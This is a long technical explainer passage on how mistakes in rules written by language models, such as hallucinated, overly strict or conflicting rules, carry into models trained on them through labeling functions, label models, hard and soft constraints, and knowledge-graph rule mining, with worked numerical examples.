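# How errors in rules written by language models pass into the models trained on them

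## Rules written by language models and how a learner uses them

A machine-learning model gets its behavior from training, in which an algorithm feeds it examples and adjusts its internal numbers so that its outputs better match a signal, such as labels people have attached to pictures or points for a correct answer. Rules have long supplemented that signal. A rule is an explicit statement that covers many examples at once, such as "an Austrian postal code has four digits." Experts used to write rules by hand. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write them too.

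The language model that writes the rules is the generator, and the model that trains with them is the learner. The learner is often a small network built for one narrow task, and sometimes another language model. Generators make mistakes, and a wrong rule can do more harm than a wrong answer in a chat because it can affect every prediction the learner makes afterwards, including predictions about cases nobody considered when the rule was added.

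### Why generate rules at all

People who can write good rules are scarce. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes translating expert knowledge into logical formulas as a key bottleneck for models that have to respect such knowledge. Computer security has the same shortage. *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 380 of 7,415 existing rules in two common scanner formats dealt with open-source software packages, a fast-growing target for attackers.

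Labels also cost money. A person has to be paid to look at each street photograph and sort it into "drive on" or "wait", while a finished rule can sort a million of them for almost nothing.

The third attraction is that people can read a rule. Bortolotti and colleagues defend their method on this ground: experts can inspect a generated formula and correct it, which nobody can do with the millions of numbers inside a network. But someone still has to check the rule, and that takes work. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) showed generated rules for spotting network intrusions to ten security specialists. For the rules they would not deploy, the specialists rated the effort of repair at 4.25 on a five-point scale, and one remarked that an engineer would first have to "research the vulnerability from the ground up". When asked about modifying generated rules in general,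 the same group gave a rating of 2.6.

### How a rule enters training

Most of what follows uses a simple example from Bortolotti and colleagues: if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward. A learner might receive a picture of a street and output three yes-or-no values, for "green", "clear" and "forward".

The rule can serve as one vote on how to label each picture. A small program, called a labeling function, votes "forward" if it finds a green light and a clear road, and otherwise abstains. A statistical model combines its votes with those of other programs into one training label per picture, so the other programs may outvote a faulty one. The learner receives only the label, not the rule.

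The rule has far more force as a hard constraint, because it makes a violating output impossible, no matter how many examples of that output the network is trained on. Suppose the network without the constraint gives a probability of 30% to "green, clear, stays put" and 35% to "green, clear, moves forward", with the rest spread over other combinations. The constraint sets the first probability to zero and scales up the others until they add up to 100%, which raises "moves forward" to 50%.

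A soft constraint allows every output but adds a penalty during training, which grows with the probability the learner gives to outputs that violate it. If thousands of labeled pictures show cars waiting at a green light on a clear road, the labels can outweigh the penalty. In the version Bortolotti and colleagues tested, the soft constraint applies only during training, so afterward the learner keeps only whatever tendency the penalty instilled.

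Some learners produce a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. For these learners, a rule restricts which arrows are allowed, such as by permitting one from the traffic light to the car's motion but not the reverse. The learning algorithm then searches only the graphs that satisfy the rule.

Finally, a rule can supply a reward. The learner tries out answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a verifier, which automatically accepts or rejects each answer, or a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge model applies. Unlike the other routes, this one pushes the learner toward whatever scores well, including answers that score well only because the rule is wrong.

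### What can be wrong with a rule

The most basic error is a rule that no program can parse, for example because a bracket is missing or a function name does not exist. Bortolotti and colleagues asked eleven openly available models to formalize constraints, and the share of output with such errors ranged from 3.9% to 62.8% across the models. These errors are easy to detect because the software stops and reports them, and the generator can then try again.

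A hallucinated rule parses correctly, but neither the generator's sources nor the domain support it. For example, a generator given a traffic code that never mentions horns might add a rule that a car sounds its horn whenever the light turns green.

Other rules have a basis but get its boundaries wrong. Suppose the correct rule is "if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward". Of the eight combinations of these three yes-or-no values, it excludes only "green, clear, stays put". If the generator drops the condition about the road and writes "if the light is green, the car moves forward", the rule also excludes "green, blocked, stays put", which is valid because a car should stay put behind an accident. This rule is strict, meaning that it admits only valid combinations but forbids some valid ones. The rule "if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward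 or stays put" excludes nothing. It is permissive, meaning that it admits every valid combination and at least one invalid one. A generator that mishandles a "not" can make both errors at once, and Bortolotti and colleagues call the resulting formula incomparable with the correct one.

Three measures quantify these differences. Precision is the fraction of the items a rule accepts that are valid. Recall is the fraction of all valid items that the rule accepts. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high.

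| Rule | Combinations admitted | Of these, valid | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and clear: forward (correct) | 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Green: forward (strict) | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Green and clear: forward or stays put (permissive) | 8 | 7 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Green and blocked: forward (both errors) | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The strict and permissive rules have nearly the same F1, but they affect a learner very differently when used as hard constraints. With the permissive rule, the learner can still learn from examples that cars rarely wait at a green light on an open road. The strict rule prevents it from giving the correct output when there is a green light and an accident, because it must predict either that the car moves forward or that the light isn't green. F1 therefore understates how much recall matters for hard constraints.

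The last kind of error is a conflict between two rules, which occurs when they require incompatible outputs for at least one input. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) requires a valid report of a conflict to describe a situation in which both rules apply and explain why nothing in the context, such as an exception or an order of precedence, resolves it. For example, the driving rule could be combined with a second rule, "if a pedestrian is at the crossing, the car stays put". Each rule is reasonable alone, and the two are compatible on most pictures. But when a picture shows a green light, a clear road and a pedestrian at the crossing, no output satisfies both. A learner trained with both rules as hard constraints would then have to classify one of those three as absent.

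Such conflicts are hard to find by reading. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) describes a small test with coding rules in which two rules conflicted without sharing any vocabulary. Two current language models were given the existing rules and one of the pair as an addition, and in all five attempts they failed to name the other rule. The paper also tested deliberately opposed pairs, and one model caught nine of eleven while the other caught five. The pairs were artificial, so these figures don't estimate how often models miss conflicts in real rule sets, but they show how much the outcome depends on which model reads the rules.

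Rules can also conflict without anyone planting the conflict. In early trials for *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025), a language model that wrote rules for checking database columns occasionally produced mutually exclusive ones. The paper attributes these mainly to hallucination and to the model seeing inconsistent data samples from round to round. A second language model looked for conflicts and recommended which rules to discard.

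### Random and systematic errors

A tired person labeling street pictures may get one in twenty wrong. These errors are random. They go in either direction and don't cluster on any particular kind of picture, so over enough pictures they largely cancel. The strict rule from the table makes a systematic error. It gets every picture wrong in which the light is green but the road is blocked and the car rightly waits, and always in the same way. Ten times as many of those pictures bring ten times as many identical errors, so more data of the same sort only reinforces the error.

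Writing a rule down can turn a random error into a systematic one. A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so it may write a correct rule in response to one request and a false one in response to the next. Whichever version goes into training then applies to every matching input. Asking ten times and keeping the majority version works well if the model's errors are random. If they are systematic, the model makes the same mistake all ten times, which looks like agreement on a correct rule.

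In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) report errors that persisted across repeated runs. In March 2026 they had Claude Opus 4.6 apply an invented law on spacecraft certification, full of exceptions to exceptions, and it decided 61 of 68 cases correctly. They reran the seven failures ten times each, and all 70 runs gave the wrong answer. Rewording the prompt cut the wrongful rejections from seven to four but introduced 20 wrongful approvals. By April most of the original failures had disappeared under the same model name, without notice, so an error can occur consistently in one version of a generator and be absent from the next. The study comes from a company that was testing its own rule engine against language models, and it examines how models apply rules. Models may plausibly repeat errors as consistently when they write rules, but this experiment did not test that.

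### How often generated rules are wrong

Several groups have counted errors in generated rules that a scanner or database applies directly, with no learner involved. In this setting the rules pick out bad items, so precision is the share of alarms that are justified, and recall is the share of bad items that set off an alarm. *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example of a rule that flags Austrian postal codes beginning with "A-". The rule catches "A-1220" and "A-4020", misses "A6020", and raises no false alarm, so its precision is 1 and its recall is two thirds.

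For intrusion detection, Di Filippo and colleagues counted a rule as hallucinated if it contained a network address that appeared nowhere in the material given to the generator, or if it referred to a vulnerability or exploit unrelated to that material. Both signs are easy to spot. By this count, 2.81% of rules were hallucinated when the generators worked from descriptions of vulnerabilities, and 12.91% when they also received sample attack code. The sample code increased the share perhaps because it contains its own addresses, which the generators copy. The researchers also suspect that models reproduce addresses from published rules they memorized in training, which would make the error recurring rather than random.

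Both percentages are lower bounds. The researchers first removed the rules with obvious signs of error, and the ten specialists still judged only 37.5% of the rest fit for use. One rule was meant to report an attack on SSH, a remote-login service, but its pattern matched file-sharing traffic.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write 763 rules for recognizing malicious software packages. They report a precision of 85.2%, a recall of 91.8% and an F1 of 88.4%. The test set makes the rules look better than they are, because it held 1,633 malicious packages and only 500 legitimate ones. The published figures imply that the rules flagged about 260 of the legitimate packages. Flagging every package would have scored an F1 of about 87%. A second pass merged and revised the model's drafts, and a compiler sent faulty rules back for repair. Without these steps, precision fell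 to 62.9% and recall to 56.8%. Of the finished rules, 127 matched no malicious package, and about 40 had a precision close to zero.

Glock and colleagues had language models write data-quality rules, which check database entries such as addresses and flight times. According to the paper's summary, 87% to 100% of the rules were executable when the prompt listed the permitted functions with their parameters, though the paper's own breakdown goes as low as 58% for one model on one dataset. The executable rules reached a mean F1 of only 0.66, even when tested on the same entries that had prompted them. They did best (0.87) on fields with extra text in them and worst (0.4) on entries whose values contradicted each other, such as a postal code from one city beside the name of another. Telling the model which column was wrong, and in what way, raised F1 by 0.33 on average, so much of the difficulty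 lay in noticing the error.

Most of the generators in these counts were small or are now dated, and a stronger one might do better. The larger problem with applying the numbers to training is that a false alarm in a scanner takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time, while the harm from a false rule in training depends on how the rule is used. If one rule in eight is hallucinated, the errors might have little effect when a hundred rules vote, but a single false rule used as a hard constraint can exclude the right answer. The effect of generated rules therefore depends on whether the learner absorbs their errors and repeats them about as often as the rules do, averages them out against better evidence, or amplifies them so that they become more frequent.

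## Labeling functions: when rules vote on training labels

A false rule affects a trained model least when it is one of many rules that vote on each label. Researchers call this programmatic weak supervision, or data programming after the paper that introduced it, *Data Programming* (2016). People wrote the rules in 2016. Language models now write them too, but the statistical models that combine the votes, called label models, are often the same. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025), for instance, uses code-writing models such as OpenAI's Codex to write the rules, then feeds them into standard label models. The simplest label models assume that rules make mistakes independently of each other, which is doubtful when one language model wrote them all.

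### From a keyword to a training label

Suppose someone has 20,000 unlabeled film reviews and wants a small model that sorts reviews into positive and negative. *Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* (Guan, Chen and Koudas, 2023) introduces DataSculpt, a system for such cases. It prompts a language model (GPT-3.5 by default) with one review at a time to get a label and the words that point to it. If the model returns the label "negative" and the word "silly", DataSculpt creates a rule that votes negative on every review containing "silly" and abstains on the rest. Keywords don't work when the task is to identify how two things are related, because the word "cause" alone doesn't show what causes what. For those tasks, the model writes text patterns instead, such as a chemical's name followed by "-induced" and a disease's name.

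*Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) writes such a labeling function as λ: X → Y ∪ {⊥}, where X is the set of inputs, Y is the set of classes and ⊥ means the function abstains. Generated rules abstain most of the time. The average DataSculpt rule voted on fewer than 4% of the film reviews, and it took nearly 90 rules to give 93% of the reviews at least one vote.

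The label model turns the votes on each review into a probability for each class, and the learner trains on these probabilities. Training usually excludes reviews on which every rule abstains.

Rules often conflict, and the pipeline is designed to handle this. A review that calls a film "silly but heartwarming" may get one positive vote and one negative vote, so a simple count would end in a tie. A label model gives more weight to the rule with the higher estimated accuracy, but it has to estimate accuracy without any correct labels to compare against.

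### How agreement reveals accuracy

Two rules that are usually right must usually agree with each other. A label model runs this reasoning backwards and infers accuracy from agreement.

Write each vote as +1 or −1, and the unknown true label y in the same way. The product v₁y is +1 when rule 1 is right and −1 when it is wrong. Its average is therefore a₁ = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 1 for a perfect rule and 0 for a coin toss. Nobody can compute this average directly because y is unknown. But y² is always 1, so v₁v₂ = (v₁y)(v₂y). If the two rules make their mistakes independently, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

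E₁₂ = E[v₁v₂] = a₁a₂

The left side needs no labels, only a count of how often the two rules agree. A third rule adds two more equations of this kind, E₁₃ = a₁a₃ and E₂₃ = a₂a₃, and solving the three together gives

a₁ = √(E₁₂ · E₁₃ / E₂₃)

If three independent rules are each 80% accurate, each has a = 0.6 and each pair has E = 0.36, so the formula correctly returns √0.36 = 0.6. FlyingSquid, a commonly used label model, works with triplets of rules in this way. Other label models fit a full probability model to the whole table of votes, but they use the same information.

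Taking the positive square root also assumes that the rules do better than chance. Three rules that are each wrong 80% of the time agree with each other exactly as often as three that are right 80% of the time, so the formula would rate both sets as 80% accurate.

Agreement can also be weak evidence, because rules that mostly abstain seldom vote on the same input. In DataSculpt's runs on 96,000 news articles, the average rule voted on roughly 0.3% of them. If two such rules voted independently, they would overlap on about one article. Related words tend to appear together, so the real overlap is probably larger, but many pairs will still have very few shared votes to compare.

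### What shared mistakes do to the estimate

Now suppose rules 1 and 2 share most of their mistakes. All three rules are still 80% accurate, but the first two agree on 90% of inputs, so E₁₂ rises to 0.8 while E₁₃ and E₂₃ stay at 0.36. For rules 1 and 2, the formula gives √(0.8 × 0.36 / 0.36) ≈ 0.89, an accuracy of about 95%. For rule 3, it gives √(0.36 × 0.36 / 0.8) ≈ 0.40, an accuracy of about 70%. Shared mistakes raise E₁₂ just as shared correct answers do, so the formula overestimates the accuracy of rules 1 and 2 and underestimates that of rule 3, whose errors are independent of theirs.

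Suppose both classes are equally common. Rules 1 and 2 are then both right on 75% of inputs, both wrong on 15%, and split on the remaining 10%. They agree with each other against rule 3 on 27% of inputs, and they are right in 15 of those 27 percentage points, so their answer has a 56% chance of being correct. The label model assigns it a 99% chance because it uses inflated accuracy estimates and treats the two votes as separate evidence. A simple majority vote would pick the same labels here, but the label model gives the learner wrong labels with almost full confidence on 12% of all inputs.

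With more rules, the label model can do much worse than that. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a widely used system for weak supervision, gives an extreme example with ten rules. Five always vote alike and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and 99% accurate. If the label model assumes that all ten are independent, the most likely accuracies are 100% for the first five and 50% for the others. This is because rules with independent errors would always agree only if they were perfect, and the good rules agree with the supposedly perfect ones only about half the time.

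The usual remedy is to let the label model learn which rules depend on each other. *Data Programming* already let users specify these dependencies by hand. *Snorkel* estimates them from the votes, and took 15 seconds to find the correlated pairs among 100 rules applied to 10,000 data points. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) tested this on a task about chemicals and diseases by adding random rules with correlated votes. Once the model had learned the dependencies, the random rules no longer outvoted the real ones.

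This works because some pairs agree unusually often compared with the rest. If one generator wrote every rule, there may be no independent pairs to compare with. Suppose the generator would label 84% of reviews correctly, and each of its rules matches the generator's label 95% of the time, with independent mismatches. Every rule is then about 80% accurate, and every pair has E = 0.8. The formula estimates each rule's accuracy at 95%, and the error can't be detected from the votes, no matter how many rules there are. The label model's estimate is correct for how often each rule matches the generator's label, but too high for how often the rule is right.

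### Do rules from one generator share mistakes?

There is good reason to expect rules written by the same language model to be wrong on the same inputs. A model that writes a rule treating "call" as a sign of a friendly text message will probably treat "phone" and "ring" the same way. A direct test would collect many rules from one model and compare how often two of them are wrong on the same input with the rate expected by chance.

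Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022) came closest to such a count in *Language Models in the Loop*. They turned rules that experts had written as code into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a YouTube comment asks the reader to do something, and had a language model answer each question for each comment. For every pair of questions, they measured the share of comments on which both answers led to the same wrong label. T0++, an openly available model, made fewer shared errors than the smaller GPT-3 models they tested. The votes from one of those, Babbage, were strongly correlated.

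Smith and colleagues then compared learners trained on the combined votes with learners trained on the answers to one direct question, such as "is this comment spam?". With T0++, the combined votes raised accuracy on YouTube comments from 58.7% to 92.0%. With Babbage, they raised it from 78.5% to 85.1%, but on text messages they lowered F1 from 32.2 to 23.6. These results fit the theory that voting helps less when errors coincide, though the models also differed in how well they answered single questions. Because people wrote the questions, the experiment only shows how errors in applying rules coincide. Errors in writing rules might coincide more or less often.

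DataSculpt offers indirect evidence that near-copies of written rules may receive too much weight. It discards a new rule if its votes match an existing rule's on more than 95% of the inputs where either one votes. When Guan and colleagues switched off this filter, the accuracy of the resulting labels for Yelp reviews fell from 81.5% to 76.1%, even though the average accuracy of the rules rose slightly, from 77.2% to 77.6%. For film reviews, label accuracy fell from 79.9% to 75.9%, while average rule accuracy rose from 72.6% to 73.2%.

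But the learner did better without the filter on nine of the twelve datasets, though the difference was often smaller than the variation between runs. Guan and colleagues suspect that the generator repeats its good rules. If so, repetition is a sign of quality as well as a source of false confidence, and a label model can't distinguish the two from the votes alone.

*Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (Li, Gilad and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of combining votes from faulty rules. A simple majority vote labeled 68.5% of the data correctly, while three label models, which estimate each rule's accuracy, managed only 53.8% to 61.9%. After the rules were repaired, all four methods scored between 67% and 70%. So estimating accuracies gave worse labels than a majority vote until the rules were reasonably good. Shared mistakes could explain this, but so could rules that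 do worse than chance. It is also unclear from the paper whether a language model or an older tool wrote these rules.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Structure Learning in Prompted Weak Supervision* (2024) has the language model judge how similar its labeling functions are and uses those judgments to estimate their dependencies. This should catch two rules that mean the same thing, but it seems less likely to catch two dissimilar rules that fail for the same reason, because the model would have to identify the source of its own errors.

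The alternative is to get votes from different sources. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) looks for wrong answers in benchmarks that test whether models can translate questions into database queries. Four models from different families write queries, and labeling functions compare each query with the official one, including on its results, its structure and its fit to the wording of the question. Votes from different categories of function had an average correlation of only 0.081. The full system, which also learns which model to trust on which kind of query, found the wrong answers with an F1 of 0.919, compared with 0.890 for a majority vote of the four models.

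Zhou and colleagues also calculate how much independence would reduce the chance of a shared error. If four models are each right 65% of the time and err independently, the chance that all four are wrong and agree is at most 0.35⁴, or about 1.5%. If they shared all their errors, it would be 35%. The researchers measured a low correlation between their functions' votes, which suggests that the functions pick up different evidence, but they did not measure the correlation between errors. They also chose the categories with this in mind, which a generator asked for fifty keywords does not do.

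### Generated rules against expert rules

Guan and colleagues tested DataSculpt on 12 datasets, from spam to biomedical abstracts. They gave the generator 50 texts per run and averaged the results over five runs. For ten of the datasets, they could compare DataSculpt's rules with rules written by human experts, using the same label model and type of learner.

With the basic prompt, the generated rules led to a better learner than expert rules did on four datasets (YouTube spam, film reviews, Yelp reviews and finding married couples in the news) and a worse one on six. The gap was widest in biomedicine. On the task of deciding whether a chemical causes a disease, the learner reached an F1 of 15.8 with generated rules, against 54.7 with expert rules. A version with GPT-4 and ten sampled responses per text reached 33.7. Both generators are now old, and a current model might know much more biomedicine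 and score higher.

| Dataset | Who wrote the rules | Training texts with a vote | Labels that were correct | Learner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Experts | 83% | 74% | 85% |
| Yelp reviews | GPT-3.5 | 90% | 79% | 87% |
| Types of question (TREC) | Experts | 95% | 51% | 59% |
| Types of question (TREC) | GPT-3.5 | 13% | 96% | 44% |
| Chemicals and proteins (ChemProt) | Experts | 86% | 57% | 54% |
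| Chemicals and proteins (ChemProt) | GPT-3.5 | 15% | 56% | 27% |

On Yelp, the learner was more accurate than the labels it trained on. Its input is the whole review, so if the rules' errors are scattered, they can average out in training, and the learner can still use the other words to classify the review correctly. Voting is attractive because it averages out errors in the same way.

On the question task, the generated rules produced far more accurate labels than the experts' rules, but the learner trained on those labels did worse. The generated rules covered only 13% of the questions, perhaps the ones with the plainest wording, so the learner got little training on how to label the rest. Across all the datasets, Guan and colleagues found that rule accuracy correlated more strongly with the learner's score than coverage did. But these two tasks show that the rules a generator fails to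 write can harm the learner more than the false rules it writes.

Missing rules can also cause false labels. On the chemical-disease task, the generator usually refused to write rules for "no causal link", since no particular word signals the absence of a link. Guan and colleagues therefore gave that label to every text on which no rule voted, including any that described a real causal link the rules missed. They had about 17 rules, each voting on about 1% of texts, so more than 80% of the labels came from this default.

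Two smaller generators, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, often invented their own example texts and wrote rules about those instead of the text in the prompt. These rules are hallucinated, although a keyword taken from an invented review may still be a good one. A wrong label can also produce a good rule. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that mislabels "will never come again" as positive and extracts the rule that "come again" is positive, which is mostly true.

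### Filters before the vote

DataSculpt also checks each rule before letting it vote. A validity filter rejects keywords longer than three words, patterns that don't parse and labels that don't exist. An accuracy filter tests the rule on a small set of labeled texts and removes it if it is right less than 60% of the time.

Without the accuracy filter, the average accuracy of the ChemProt rules fell from 50% to 20%, and models trained on the resulting labels got worse on ten of the twelve datasets. But the filter can only test rules that vote on at least one labeled text. In DataSculpt, a rule that votes on none of them passes by default. The YouTube task had 120 labeled comments for this test. A rule that votes on one comment in 200 has a 55% chance of missing all 120, and it would then label about eight of the 1,586 training comments untested.

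A rule that favors the common class can also pass the threshold easily. Only about 13% of the messages in the text-message dataset are spam, so a rule that voted "legitimate" on randomly chosen messages would be right about 87% of the time, far above 60%, without using their content.

*Language Models Enable Simple Systems for Generating Structured Views* (Arora, Yang and colleagues, 2023) argues that generated rules need this kind of screening more than human ones do. Its system, Evaporate, has a language model write functions that pull facts out of documents, such as a player's college from a basketball biography. More than half of the functions scored below 50 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct text, and over 40% scored below 25. The functions also returned an empty result both when a document lacked the fact and when they had failed to find it, so an empty result could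 be either an answer or an abstention.

Arora and colleagues had no labels to test against, so they had the language model read up to ten documents itself and removed every function that scored 0.5 or lower against the model's answers. This filter catches broken functions but does less about errors the functions share with the model, because a function that repeats the model's misreading scores better than one that gets the fact right. Their theoretical guarantee accounts for the model's error rate but weakens as that rate grows.

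### Repairing rules

A filter can only keep a rule or throw it away. Li and colleagues instead change rules with a system called RuleCleaner. Their running example is a rule for Amazon reviews that votes positive whenever a review contains "star" or "stars". It works for "five stars" and fails for "one star. rather poorly written". (The rule came from Witan, an older tool that is not a language model, but a language model could easily write the same one.)

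RuleCleaner starts from a small set of reviews with known labels and a table of how each rule voted on each review. An integer program, which is an optimization over whole-number variables, then changes as few of those votes as possible to meet three requirements: enough rules must vote on each review, enough of the votes on each review must be correct, and each rule must be correct often enough when it votes. Li and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds for all three to about 0.7.

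The program only decides how the rules should have voted. To make a rule vote that way, RuleCleaner adds conditions to it, choosing at each step the word that best separates the reviews that need different labels. The star rule gets a check for the word "one", so a review with both "star" and "one" now counts as negative, while other reviews with "star" still count as positive. This fixes the known failures but can cause new ones. For example, "five stars, one of my favorites" would now get a negative vote.

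RuleCleaner keeps its changes small to avoid fitting a handful of examples too closely. It treats the label model as a black box, so it offers no guarantee for the rest of the data. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write 14 to 23 rules per dataset, and after repair, label accuracy improved on eight of nine datasets. The largest gains came on two datasets for which GPT-4o had written rules that voted for the wrong class. One of its rules for text messages voted "legitimate" on any message containing words such as "call", "message", "buy" or "help", although "call" and "message" are frequent in spam.

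The method needs more labels than it appears to. The researchers used at most 150 examples per dataset, but they chose them so that the label model had labeled half correctly and half incorrectly. If the label model is 80% accurate, someone has to check about 375 examples to find 75 errors. Repair also makes the rules longer and so harder for people to read, which weakens one of their advantages. With 40 examples, the repaired rules for text messages had an average depth of 11 conditions.

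Li and colleagues also gave GPT-4-turbo the rules and labeled examples and asked it to improve the rules, but it did less well than RuleCleaner. Label accuracy rose from 60% to 70% on Amazon reviews and from 71% to 81% on fake news, while RuleCleaner reached 77% and 92%. After GPT-4-turbo's changes, half of the predictions that had been correct on the Amazon examples no longer were. The model tended to add synonyms without changing which label a rule assigned. It extended the positive star rule to "rating", "rated" and "out of five", with a comment that this captured more variations, so the rule would now also count "rated one out of five" as praise. One trial on two datasets is limited evidence, but it shows how asking a language model to revise rules can spread an error to new inputs.

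### Skipping the rules

A language model that can write rules for detecting spam can also label the messages itself. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on seven datasets, and GPT-4o, labeling texts without any examples, was the most accurate on six. On ChemProt, the exception, it got 27.4% right and repaired rules got 37.9%. But the ChemProt rules came from earlier research, and RuleCleaner had labeled examples, so this result doesn't show that generated rules are better than direct labeling.

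The main argument for rules is that they save money and time. The GPT-4o labels cost $254, which Li and colleagues call prohibitive, although many companies would readily pay it. A smaller model that they ran on their own computer, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, took between 56 and 1,312 times as long as RuleCleaner and was less accurate on most datasets. Rules become more attractive as the data grows, because the generator writes them only once, however many texts there are.

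In Arora and colleagues' tests, a single generated function per fact scored 13.8 F1 points below the language model reading every document itself. Many functions, filtered and combined by a label model, scored 10.1 points above it, and with 10,000 documents the language model had to process 110 times less text. Filtering accounts for some of that gain, but combining the functions could have added little if they had all failed on the same documents. Arora and colleagues had encouraged variety by using two prompts, one that steered the model toward text patterns and one that let it use any Python library.

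Direct labeling avoids the risk that a single bad keyword will mislabel thousands of texts. The generator's misconceptions can still produce wrong labels, and if each text gets one label from one model, there are no disagreements between labels that could reveal those misconceptions.

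## Rules mined for knowledge graphs and scored against data

A label model has no correct answers to work with, so it can only compare rules with each other. A knowledge graph allows a more direct test, because it already contains many of the facts a good rule should predict. A knowledge graph is a database whose entries, called triples, link two things by a relation, such as (Alice, mother of, Bob). Even graphs with a million triples lack many true ones, and rules can fill some of the gaps. For example, if X is the mother of Z, and Z is the father of Y, then X is the grandmother of Y. A program can add this conclusion for every pair of people who fit the premise.

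### Asking a language model for rules

Older programs found such rules by searching the graph for recurring patterns, which becomes slow as the number of relations grows. *ChatRule* (Luo, Ju and colleagues, 2023) has a language model propose the rules instead. It takes one relation at a time, such as "husband of", picks some couples from the graph, and looks for other routes from one person to the other, such as from a father to his daughter to her mother. It replaces the names with X, Y and Z, shows the language model 50 of these routes, and asks for the most important rules. It does this ten times with different samples. For a family graph with 12 relations, this produced 1,200 rules and cost 88 cents.

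One of the generated rules was that if X is the husband of Z, and Z is the brother of Y, then X is the husband of Y. Under this rule, a man would be listed as the husband of his spouse's sibling. Luo and colleagues cite it as a hallucination.

ChatRule scores each rule against the graph, then applies the rules without training another model. To answer "whose husband is Tom?", it finds each person whom at least one rule gives as an answer and adds up the scores of the rules that give that person. Because no model is trained on the rules, deleting a false rule also removes its effect.

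### Support and confidence

Suppose the rule "if X lives in Y, then X was born in Y" has 100 matches in the graph, each a pair of a person and the place where that person lives. The graph lists that place as the person's birthplace in 40 cases, a different birthplace in 30, and no birthplace in the other 30.

The rule's support is the number of confirmed matches, here 40. Its confidence is the support divided by all matches:

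confidence = 40 / 100 = 0.40

This counts every missing birthplace as evidence against the rule. The partial completeness assumption (PCA) is more lenient. It supposes that if the graph lists any birthplace for a person, it lists every birthplace that person has. The 30 people with a different birthplace then count against the rule, and the 30 with none drop out:

PCA confidence = 40 / (40 + 30) ≈ 0.57

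Luo and colleagues measured how much these scores help by hiding facts from the graph and using the rules to rank possible answers. A correct answer earned 1 point if ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and the average is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). When all rules counted equally, MRR was 0.756 on the family graph and 0.413 on a medical one. Weighting them by confidence raised it to 0.872 and 0.700, and weighting them by PCA confidence raised it to 0.906 and 0.780. There were many weak rules to suppress, since the average PCA confidence was only 0.34 on the family graph and 0.38 on the medical one. *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses support and confidence, applying them to rules whose premises branch or loop.

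### How a false rule gets a good score

In the example, the rule could be right for as few as 40 of the 100 matches or as many as 70, depending on the unknown birthplaces. PCA confidence is a good estimate only if the unknown cases resemble the known ones. Suppose the birthplaces came from local registers that list only people born in town. Anyone who had moved there would have no recorded birthplace, and the rule's PCA confidence would be 1 no matter how many people had moved.

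A rule that Luo and colleagues present as representative may have this problem. The rule is that if X has a child who is a politician of Y, then X is also a politician of Y. Its PCA confidence is 0.86, which they take as a sign that children usually inherit their parents' political position. But the calculation includes only parents whom the graph already lists as politicians. It leaves out a politician's mother who ran a bakery, for example, so the rule could score 0.86 and still be wrong about most parents of politicians.

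Another rule on their list, from a graph of English words, has a perfect PCA confidence and 1,996 confirmations. Under this rule, if X has a member Z, W also has the member Z, and W is a kind of Y, then X is a kind of Y. The definition of support allows W and X to be the same. When they are, the conclusion just repeats a premise, so many of the confirmations may be trivial.

Some systems limit what the generator can write. *Structure-Internalized Rule Language Model for Faithful Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) describes one that builds rules from the graph's own relations, so a program can always look up whether a premise holds. This prevents invented relations, but it would still allow the rule about spouses' siblings.

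### How a rule trains embeddings

Rules can also help train a model that fills in missing triples. Such a model represents each person, place and relation as a list of numbers called an embedding. A formula combines a triple's three embeddings into a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the triple is to be true. Training raises the scores of recorded triples and lowers those of randomly altered ones.

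To add a rule, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Knowledge Graph Embedding with Iterative Guidance from Soft Rules*, use product logic, in which "and" means multiplication and "not" means subtraction from 1. Let b be the score of the premise and h the score of the conclusion. The rule fails to the extent that the premise is true and the conclusion is false, which is b(1 − h). Its truth value is therefore

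truth(b implies h) = 1 − b(1 − h) = b·h − b + 1

If h rises by a small amount, the truth value rises by b times that amount, so the upward pressure on the conclusion is proportional to the premise's score. The pressure is close to its maximum when the premise scores 0.95 and slight when it scores 0.05, whether the rule is true or false. People's current homes are recorded facts with high scores, so the rule about birthplaces puts strong upward pressure on nearly every conclusion it reaches.

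The rule's truth value also rises when the premise's score b falls, so a false rule may lower the score of a true premise if training can change both scores. With b = 0.9 and h = 0.2, the truth value rises at a rate of 0.9 as the conclusion's score h increases and 0.8 as b decreases. Guo and colleagues avoid lowering premise scores this way by using the rule only to set targets for conclusions.

Their method alternates between two steps. It first gives each conclusion that is missing from the graph a target slightly above its current score:

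target = current score + C · λ · b

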